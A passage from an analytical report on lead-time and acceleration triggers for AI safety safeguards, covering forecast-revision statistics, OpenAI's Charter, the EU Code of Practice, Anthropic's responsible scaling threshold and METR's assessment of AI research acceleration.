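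Tadepalli (2026) raises the most detailed objections in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, having at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli cites a model in which doubling the trend in computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so the two causes probably grow together.

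Tadepalli also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts to a much smaller speedup of about 1.3 times. That figure excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, so it probably understates the total effect.

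Another objection is that AI could automate AI research without mastering other fields, because those fields need data that is harder to collect. This is a good reason to doubt early dates for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but it does not affect a company whose threshold is the automation of AI research.

The cause of the acceleration matters less for the next year than for later years. If progress is faster, AI reaches thresholds sooner whether the cause is AI or computing power. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation gave 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher even though it assumed no further acceleration, and a projection of staff's self-reported speedups gave mid-2028. Tadepalli's objections imply that those dates are too early if the extra computing power was a one-time increase or the staff exaggerated their speedups.

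### How much error should a rule allow for?

A company should assume that estimated lead times for test scores are too long. The three-month margin in the earlier example is far too small. Kokotajlo's estimated lead time to a Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 28 months in August 2026 to at most about 14 in November, although only three months had passed. Halving the lead time is reasonable for forecasters who follow the latest trends closely. For the median of a broad panel, the FrontierMath error suggests dividing by four.

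With a 12-month safeguard and a three-month margin, the company would then start when specialists gave a lead time of 30 months, or when a broad panel gave 60. If the forecast turns out to be right, starting at 30 months instead of 15 costs an extra $75 million, using the earlier figure of $5 million for each month that the safeguard is ready sooner.

If the specialists' lead times are twice the true ones, a company that waits for a forecast of 15 months really has seven and a half, and its safeguard will be four and a half months late. At $20 million a month, the exposure costs $90 million. Starting at a forecast of 30 months avoids this loss and costs an extra $37.5 million, a net saving of $52.5 million. If the forecast is either right or double the true lead time, the earlier start saves money on average when the chance that it is double is above about 59 percent. If exposure costs $50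 million a month, a chance of 29 percent is enough.

These allowances should not be permanent. Most of the large errors came from a single period when AI progress sped up and forecasters were slow to believe it. Specialists may already have corrected this mistake by assuming faster progress, in which case a company that also halves their lead times would be correcting it twice. At each review, the company could compare past forecasts of less advanced abilities with the dates when AI gained them, and adjust the allowance. It should do this separately for test scores and for trials with people, since forecasters have erred in opposite directions on the two.

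Dividing the panel's lead time by four would still not have been enough for the virology test. A company that planned to start work when the panel's lead time fell to 60 months would still have been waiting in early 2025, because most participants didn't expect AI to do well on the test until after 2030. Any company that uses a lead-time trigger therefore also needs a capability trigger, so that it must act on an unexpected test result whatever the forecast.

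## What does the speed of shortening add?

In 2026, forecasters moved many of their dates earlier, some more than once. A company whose forecast date moves earlier at every review may conclude that it will keep moving, and that the true lead time is shorter than the latest forecast. Whether that conclusion is right depends on why the date moved.

Suppose a company's forecasters estimate a lead time of 30 months, and six months later they estimate 18. If they had learned nothing new, they would have estimated 24, because six months had passed. New evidence accounts for the other six months of the drop, and it moved the estimated arrival date from month 30 to month 24. The shortening rate is the six months of revision divided by the six months elapsed, which is one.

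It is tempting to extrapolate. Lead time has been shrinking by two months per month, so at that pace it will reach zero in nine months instead of 18. In general, if the lead time is L and the shortening rate stays at s, the time left is

L / (1 + s)

The difference matters to a company that needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place and wants a three-month margin. It would wait if it had 18 months left, but if it had nine, the safeguard would be three months late even if the company started today.

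Extrapolation can fail badly. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a shortening rate of 13 and a lead time of 24 years to machines that outperform people at every task. Dividing 24 by 14 gives 1.7 years, which wrongly implied that machines would reach that point in 2025.

### Why the date should not drift

A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date at the next review has a reason to give an earlier date now. To put this exactly, let T be the month in which AI crosses the threshold. The forecaster does not know what the next six months will bring, but can list the possibilities and the date that each would justify. The average of those later dates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal today's expected date:

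E[ E[T | evidence at the next review] | evidence now ] = E[T | evidence now]

A sequence of estimates with this property is called a *martingale*. If the forecasters know that progress is accelerating, their estimate of 18 months should already account for it. A company that then cuts the estimate to nine months because of the same acceleration counts that acceleration twice.

This restricts the average revision, but forecasters can still know which way a revision will probably go. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines a boat passenger who sees an 80 percent chance of a waterfall downstream and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to be deadly, so the chance of dying is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, a sign along the way will say so. The passenger has an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the chance of dying to 10 percent.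 This likely rise is consistent with the original estimate because there is also a 20 percent chance of seeing the sign, which would lower the chance of dying to zero, so the average is still 8 percent.

Large revisions should be rare. As Carlsmith points out, nobody should see more than a 50 percent chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10 percent chance that it will rise tenfold. If a company's forecasters see a 10 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold before the end of 2028, they should see at most a 40 percent chance that they will ever raise that figure to 25 percent. If they privately expect to raise it that far, their current estimate of 10 percent is too low.

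Carlsmith suspects that many people break this rule by predicting in the abstract that the next model will be much better, then becoming far more worried when they try it. A company can check for this by asking its forecasters in advance what they would estimate after each possible result. Suppose they now expect the threshold to be 30 months away. They give the next model a 70 percent chance of doing well on a key test, which would change their estimate to 20 months from today, and a 30 percent chance of doing badly, which would change it to 34. The weighted average is about 24 months, so they should bring their date forward by six months before anyone runs the test.

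### Medians and quiet months

The no-drift result applies to the *expected* date, the average over all possible dates. Forecasters seldom publish this average. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a note on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), explains that it is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that the event never happens. Most published forecasts are medians, which can drift predictably without anyone making an error.

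Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a new training method works, in which case AI gains the ability in month 12. Otherwise it gains the ability in month 60. The median is month 60. An experiment next week will show whether the method works, so there is a 40 percent chance that the median will move 48 months earlier and a 60 percent chance that it will stay the same. On average, the forecaster expects it to move about 19 months earlier. If the method instead has a 60 percent chance of working, the median is month 12 and the forecaster expects it to move about 19 months later. The company can avoid these predictable shifts by tracking the probability that AI gains the ability before a fixed calendar date, since a coherent forecaster cannot expect that probability to rise or fall on average.

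The expected date also moves later if time simply passes without AI crossing the threshold. If you roll a ten-sided die once a month, and a zero means that AI crosses the threshold that month, the average wait is ten months. After six months without a zero, the average remaining wait is still ten months, so the expected date has moved from month 10 to month 16. This is consistent with the no-drift result. There was a 53 percent chance of six months without a zero, and in the other 47 percent of cases the zero came in about month 3 on average, so the average across all cases is still month 10.

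Some AI forecasts work in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a method that starts in 1956, when researchers first seriously tried to build AGI, and counts every year without it as a failed attempt. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, each of which lowered the estimated chance of success in the following year. The method can also count an attempt whenever the computing power used for the largest AI system grows by 1 percent, in which case a year of rapid growth contains many attempts.

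If the forecast date stays the same through months without a crossing, forecasters have probably seen some evidence of faster progress, so a shortening rate of zero is slightly worse news than it looks.

### Do forecasters overreact or underreact?

Real forecasters may not be coherent. If they usually react too slowly, a company has reason to expect more revisions in the same direction. If they overreact, it should expect some of the last revision to reverse.

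*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for overreaction. The test measures movement by adding up the squares of each change in someone's probability. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest when the probability p is 50 percent. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. For example, the chance that two coins both land heads starts at 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to zero or 100, for a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which matches the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to zero. Someone whose movement is much larger than their fall in uncertainty, over many questions, is probably overreacting to new information.

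Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20 percent too much. Overreaction also seemed to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, each person's excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with their excess movement in the second half.

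A company could learn little from running the test on a single threshold. For a question that starts at 50 percent, a rational forecaster's total movement (the sum of squared changes) has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 2.07. A change of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04, so exceeding that limit would take 52 such changes, or 26 years of six-monthly reviews. Pooling many questions helps, but AI forecasts tend to respond to the same news, so each added question provides less evidence than an independent one would.

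Judging revisions to a forecast date also requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. The squared changes in the expected date should equal, on average, the fall in its variance. If the standard deviation is 12 months, the variance is 144, and a six-month revision accounts for 36 of that. Four such revisions account for all of it, so the forecaster should usually have little uncertainty left. A forecaster who still gives a standard deviation of 12 months has either been reacting to noise or started with too narrow a range of dates. Too narrow a range is dangerous under a lead-time rule because it makes the 10th or 25th percentile too late. Large revisions in *either* direction are therefore a reason to widen the range and act on an earlier date.

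Economic forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, reasoned that if forecasters use all the information they have, one revision should not help predict the next. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982, and suggested that forecasters avoid large, sudden changes because they dislike appearing inconsistent.

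Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a way to reconcile these results. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, a company should discount the small revisions that follow every new model, but expect further revision in the same direction after strong evidence prompts a large one.

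Forecasters can easily appear slow to update when they aren't. If they start at month 36 and AI crosses the threshold in month 24, their revisions have to add up to twelve months earlier, however well they reasoned. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, citing work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on interest rates, made the related point that people rationally learning about a slow-moving trend can revise in the same direction for years. The forecasts Todd scored were mostly too slow, but they come from one short period of AI history.

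### When the rate is useful

If a company has good evidence that its forecasters are slow to update, it can correct for this without assuming that the forecast date will keep moving at the same speed until AI arrives. Suppose the forecasters have just moved the date six months earlier, leaving a lead time of 18 months, and each revision is typically followed by another half as large. The company should expect further revisions of 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to six. The evidence the forecasters have already seen therefore justifies a lead time of 12 months, and a company with a 15-month trigger should start now. If each revision is typically only a quarter as large as the one before, further revisions add up to two months, so the corrected lead time is 16 months and the company can wait.

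To estimate this fraction, the company needs a record of repeated forecasts of the same events. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper, used seven inflation figures that respondents had each forecast about 23 times over two years. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends pooling events when there are few forecasts of each. AI forecasters have begun to publish suitable records. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* goes back to 2018, but it gives two forecasters' medians for one event, which is not enough for a reliable estimate.

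A group's average forecast can lag behind the evidence even when every active member is up to date. Suppose ten people expect AI to cross the threshold in month 30, and then a test result justifies changing that estimate to month 20. If two of them update at each review, the average moves from 30 to 28, then 26, and reaches 20 only after five reviews. The company could tell from the shortening rate that something was wrong, but it could get the right answer at once by dropping forecasts made before the test.

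The forecasting site Metaculus seems to have little of this problem. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a change on one day tended to reverse the next, probably because of noise. Only the questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum, which disappeared after two days.

A more serious problem arises when progress accelerates and the forecasting model assumes that it won't. Suppose AI must double its time horizon six more times to reach the threshold. The next doubling takes six months, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A model that assumes a constant six months per doubling puts the threshold in month 36. After the first doubling, forecasters notice the faster pace of 5.4 months per doubling and move the date to month 33. Extrapolating this shortening rate of 0.5 gives month 24, but AI crosses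 the threshold in month 28.

Here the forecasters' date was too late, and the extrapolated date was too early by about as much. The extrapolation was still a useful sign that the forecasters' model was wrong. Their best response is to add the acceleration to the model. A company that relies on someone else's published forecast can't do that, so it might reasonably choose a date between the two.

The direction of future revisions matters most when a safeguard takes longer to build than the interval between reviews. If the safeguard took two weeks and the company checked the forecast every month, it could wait and see whether the date moved again. With a twelve-month safeguard and six-monthly reviews, waiting is risky. A company that waits when its lead time is 18 months will have 12 months left at the next review if the date stays put, which is just enough to build the safeguard. If the date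 moves three months earlier in the meantime, the safeguard will be three months late, and if it moves six months earlier, six months late.

### False alarms and delay

The shortening rate is useful because it is unaffected by a constant forecasting error. If forecasters always predict a date nine months too late, their lead time is wrong, but the error cancels out in the change from one review to the next. Random errors make the shortening rate less reliable than lead time, because the change contains the errors in both estimates.

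Suppose the true date is fixed, and each estimate misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of three months. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 months. A trigger set at half a month per month fires if the estimated date moves three months earlier over six months. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, chance alone will set off the trigger in 24 percent of reviews.

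Measuring over a longer interval reduces the noise, because the rate over twelve months is the average of twelve monthly rates, but the company also takes longer to notice a real change. The last column of the table assumes that the company checks monthly and that the forecast date, after being stable, starts moving earlier by a month every month, with no noise.

| Interval over which the company measures the rate | Chance of a false alarm at any one check | Delay before the trigger detects a real change |
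|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% | 1 month |
| 3 months | 36% | 2 months |
| 6 months | 24% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 8% | 6 months |
| 24 months | 0.2% | 12 months |

The two-year interval almost eliminates false alarms, but its delay is as long as the safeguard takes to build. Averaging the dates themselves has the same trade-off. The average of the last three six-monthly estimates has a random error of 1.7 months instead of three, but if the date is moving earlier by a month every month, that average is six months too late.

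Averaging across forecasters causes no such delay if they all update at the same time. With nine forecasters whose errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm over six months falls from 24 percent to 1.7 percent. But AI forecasters' errors are not independent, because many rely on the same METR measurements. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the chance falls only to 17 percent.

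A false alarm costs more when the lead time is longer. Suppose, as before, that having a safeguard ready a month sooner costs $5 million. A company with a 15-month trigger wastes $15 million if a false alarm makes it start work when the lead time is 18 months, and $150 million if the alarm comes at 45 months. The company could therefore ignore the shortening rate until the lead time is fairly short, when starting early is cheap compared with the $20 million cost of each month without protection.

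## Which existing commitments depend on time or pace?

OpenAI made a promise in 2018 that comes close to a lead-time trigger, five years before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks. Companies have since tied most of their commitments to test results. A few still depend on a forecast date or on how fast AI is improving, but none of these requires a company to start building a safeguard when a dangerous ability is a stated number of months away.

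### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would agree the details case by case, but it suggested that the promise would typically apply once the project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

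Stated as a lead-time rule, this trigger fires when the median lead time to a rival's AGI falls below 24 months. OpenAI could stop competing fairly quickly, so the leading project would have most of the two years to take precautions without a competitor close behind.

In March 2026, critics argued that a rival had already met this condition. That argument depends heavily on whose forecast is used, which the clause does not specify. In forecasts from later that year, Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave dates more than twenty years apart for AI at roughly the level of top human experts.

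The clause also depends on more than the date. OpenAI itself must decide that a particular rival is safety-conscious, shares the right values and will build AGI first, and it would lose a great deal of money by deciding yes. If several companies are about equally close, OpenAI can reasonably deny that any of them is about to win. The clause is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI was worried about.

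The clause's status is now unclear. Altman (2026) published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, setting out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document contains no promise to stop competing and does not mention the Charter. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor, but in the document Altman neither withdrew the promise nor said that the new principles replaced the Charter. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August, with the clause intact.

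A different clause, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, did end that April. It concerned what would happen to their partnership once OpenAI built AGI. The software developer Simon Willison, who traced its wording over the years, also found that the Charter had not changed since at least March 2019.

OpenAI has therefore not formally withdrawn its promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker than the Charter because it doesn't specify what would start such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promises that OpenAI will be open about when and why its principles change, so the company could simply state whether the Charter promise still holds.

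### The EU's required forecasts

The European Commission asks companies for the forecasts that a lead-time trigger would need in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its July 2025 code of practice. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about five to fifteen companies would be subject to it.

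Signatory companies divide serious risks into tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires each company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

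A company that supplies a full distribution can apply a lead-time rule once it chooses a percentile and estimates how long the safeguard will take. A company using the 25th percentile of the forecast in the earlier worked example would start building the next tier's security today. The Code only requires it to describe that security in general terms and have it in place once a model reaches the tier.

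A range such as "between 2027 and 2031" is less useful because readers can't tell whether the company is almost certain of those dates or only fairly confident, so they can't work out the 25th percentile. The estimate also covers only the company's own models. That is appropriate for planning its own security, but a government can learn little from it about when the first company anywhere will cross the threshold.

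When an estimate shortens, the company must update its framework and record what changed and why. It must also reassess the whole framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate or soon won't be. A fall in lead time from four years to one could well provide such grounds, particularly if the next safeguard would take 18 months to build. But no fixed amount of shortening requires a reassessment, and the company makes the initial judgement itself. A shorter estimate also doesn't oblige the company to start building a safeguard.

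Regulators could still use these estimates. The Code's introductory principles recognise that companies should take current research trends into account when identifying risks, and they favour reading the commitments in light of their purpose. An official could ask a company that expects to reach a new tier in a year why it has not begun the security work. But the official would need to know whether the estimate was plausible. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit, and for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

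Companies may base their estimates on surveys, aggregate forecasts and work done jointly with other developers. A taskforce of companies that signed the Code discussed pooled forecasts in March 2026. Pooling would make it harder for one company to choose a conveniently late date and would cancel some individual errors, but it could also hide the most important information. Suppose four companies expect to reach a tier in 30 months, while a fifth has an unreleased model that justifies an estimate of 12. The average is about 26 months. If all five used that average with a 15-month trigger, none of them would reach the trigger, even though the fifth company's own estimate is below it.

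Outsiders can see little of this. Companies send their frameworks to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps people assess or reduce the risk. What they do publish may be hard to use as a trigger. For example, Anthropic has said that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it attached no probability to that date.

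### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a trigger based on the speed of progress. The trigger is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. It concerns AI that automates research. A company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is what Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration".

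Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the fastest that the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research. The accelerated rate must also be twice what the company would otherwise have expected. Finally, it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, in a way that makes further acceleration likely if the trend continues. Acceleration caused only by more staff or computing power would not meet the condition.

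Doubling the rate of progress here means that a company makes two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

Researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to achieve this. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a factor of two to three. Algorithmic progress depends on experiments as well as on researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows as usual, the pace of progress rises with the square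 root of researchers' work, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much work.

Cotra estimates that the present speedup is perhaps tenfold, because ideas get harder to find and researchers have been using up the easy ones faster. The calculation is rough, and the answers Tadepalli cites from OpenAI staff imply a far smaller effect. But if it is approximately right, a trigger based on the overall pace would fire well after AI has transformed the research. A company that also tracked how fast its researchers work would get earlier warning, though METR has repeatedly found that people's own reports of how fast they work are unreliable.

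Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry, including security that makes theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers, and controls that bind a company's own chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to all of these recommendations alone, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the most careless companies to set the pace. It has promised to try to follow them if it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

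### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, and led forecasters to revise their dates in November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models.

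The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had never released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's documents was about 1.7 times the old rate, and adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

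The confidence interval around that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also thought that most of the alternative assumptions behind its wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

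METR therefore based its overall conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, on more than the test scores. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only *well-specified tasks*, whose results a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's models are also approaching the highest possible scores on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure.

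METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later.

In the interviews, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

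Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for the findings, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, which gave it reasons to dispute a report that it was accelerating.

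The arrangement had other limits. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped this part before METR reached a conclusion. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

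These results are inconclusive for a trigger set at exactly two. The measured range runs from well below two to well above it, and METR's comparison uses the average pace over about 19 months, whereas the one in Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch had been 20 percent quicker than the average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase.

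### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This settled the question, but it took several months because the estimates were so close to the threshold.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97.

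A reader of the public report would reasonably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

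In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report and did not think the evidence adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

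In early November, Anthropic warned potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in another filing that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models. A document dated the day before the announcement had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

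If the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to recognise it. At twice the normal rate, AI would have made nearly eight months' worth of normal progress in that time. METR also found the evidence hard to interpret, so the delay does not prove bad faith, but a company that needs this long to decide whether a trigger has been met should count those months in its response time.

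Anthropic also declared the threshold met about eight months before July 2027, the date by which it hopes to complete most of its broad programme of security improvements. Under its policy, such plans are public goals rather than hard commitments. A lead-time trigger would have addressed this gap directly by requiring Anthropic to estimate, in 2025 or earlier, when AI would begin to transform AI research and how long the security work would take.

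On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In one respect, this went beyond Anthropic's written plan for the threshold, which does not list a pause in releases. But the pause does not stop the company from using stronger models in its own research, where the acceleration takes place.

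### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI set its limit much higher. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, AI reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produced a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. OpenAI's example was completing a step like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. A model could also reach this level by working as a superhuman research scientist.

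The obvious criticism of the speed condition is that it would be met too late. OpenAI itself called it a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, before the condition was met. If it then spent a year building a safeguard without stopping development, it would make another five years' worth in that time.

Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. A halt removes much of the objection if the company carries it out, but it would have to do so while its research was moving five times as fast as before and a rival's might be too.

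A fivefold speedup is extreme under the simplified arithmetic used for Anthropic's threshold. In a normal year, computing power and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress, so five times the normal pace is ten units. If computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute nine, and researchers would need to do 81 times as much work. The real figure could be much lower if OpenAI gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, but AI would still have to change the research radically before this condition applied.

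A high limit makes it easier to tell whether the condition has been met. An estimate of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves open whether progress has doubled, but it is clearly below five, so OpenAI is less likely than Anthropic to spend months debating the question. The drawback is that OpenAI's condition is met only once the acceleration is too large to miss. The framework's alternative condition, a superhuman research scientist, would also be a very late sign.

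### Faster progress and shorter forecasts

Both companies' thresholds measure how fast AI is improving, and that pace can change without any change in the forecast date. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a test score 60 points higher than today's best model achieves, and scores normally rise by 15 points a year. At that rate, AI gains the ability in month 48. The table shows three ways it could arrive in month 24 instead.

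| What happens | Points gained per year | Arrival month forecast at the start | Arrival month forecast a year later | Shortening rate over the year | Has the pace doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles unexpectedly | 30 | 48 | 24 | 2 | Yes |
| Progress doubles, as forecasters expected | 30 | 24 | 24 | 0 | Yes |
| Progress stays the same, but the ability turns out to need 30 points fewer | 15 | 48 | 24 | 2 | No |

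A trigger based on how fast lead-time estimates shorten misses the case in which forecasters were right all along, and a trigger based on progress doubling misses the case in which the danger was closer than people thought. The second case can easily happen. Kokotajlo, for example, cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years to one. In both cases, and in the case where progress does double, the lead time after a year is 12 months, so a company with a 15-month lead-time trigger would have to act.

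The pace of progress is still worth measuring separately. Measuring it can reveal an acceleration that forecasters are reluctant to believe, as many were in 2026, and doesn't require deciding how many points away the danger is. For AI that automates research, the pace is also part of the danger, because fast progress leaves less time to prepare for every other threshold. In most other cases, the pace is an input to the forecast. A company that learned its models were improving twice as fast would need to recalculate its lead time to biological, cyber and other threats, and might find that several safeguards were already overdue.

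Anthropic partly recognises this in its policy, where it explains that faster AI research alone could cause all the other threats it lists to develop very quickly. But its plan for the threshold does not include bringing forward the safeguards for each of those threats by a stated amount.

### Testing intervals and safety buffers

Many safety frameworks use time only to schedule tests. The EU Code requires companies to run simple tests throughout a model's life at points they choose in advance, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. A company that tests every three months has a time-based rule for when to look for danger, but not for when to start a safeguard.

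A testing schedule becomes more like a lead-time trigger when the company adds a *safety buffer*, a gap between the test result that raises an alarm and the level that is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, gave numbers for both the schedule and the buffer. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It would design the tests to raise the alarm while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

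The notice depends on the pace of progress, as with any buffer measured in capability. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, it takes just under ten months to grow sixfold. At double the pace, it takes about five. Those are the longest possible warnings, because a model may pass the alarm level just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. If the company tested only after each fourfold increase, the next test might come when effective compute was a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. That would leave about two months at the normal pace and one at double, far too little for a safeguard that takes a year.

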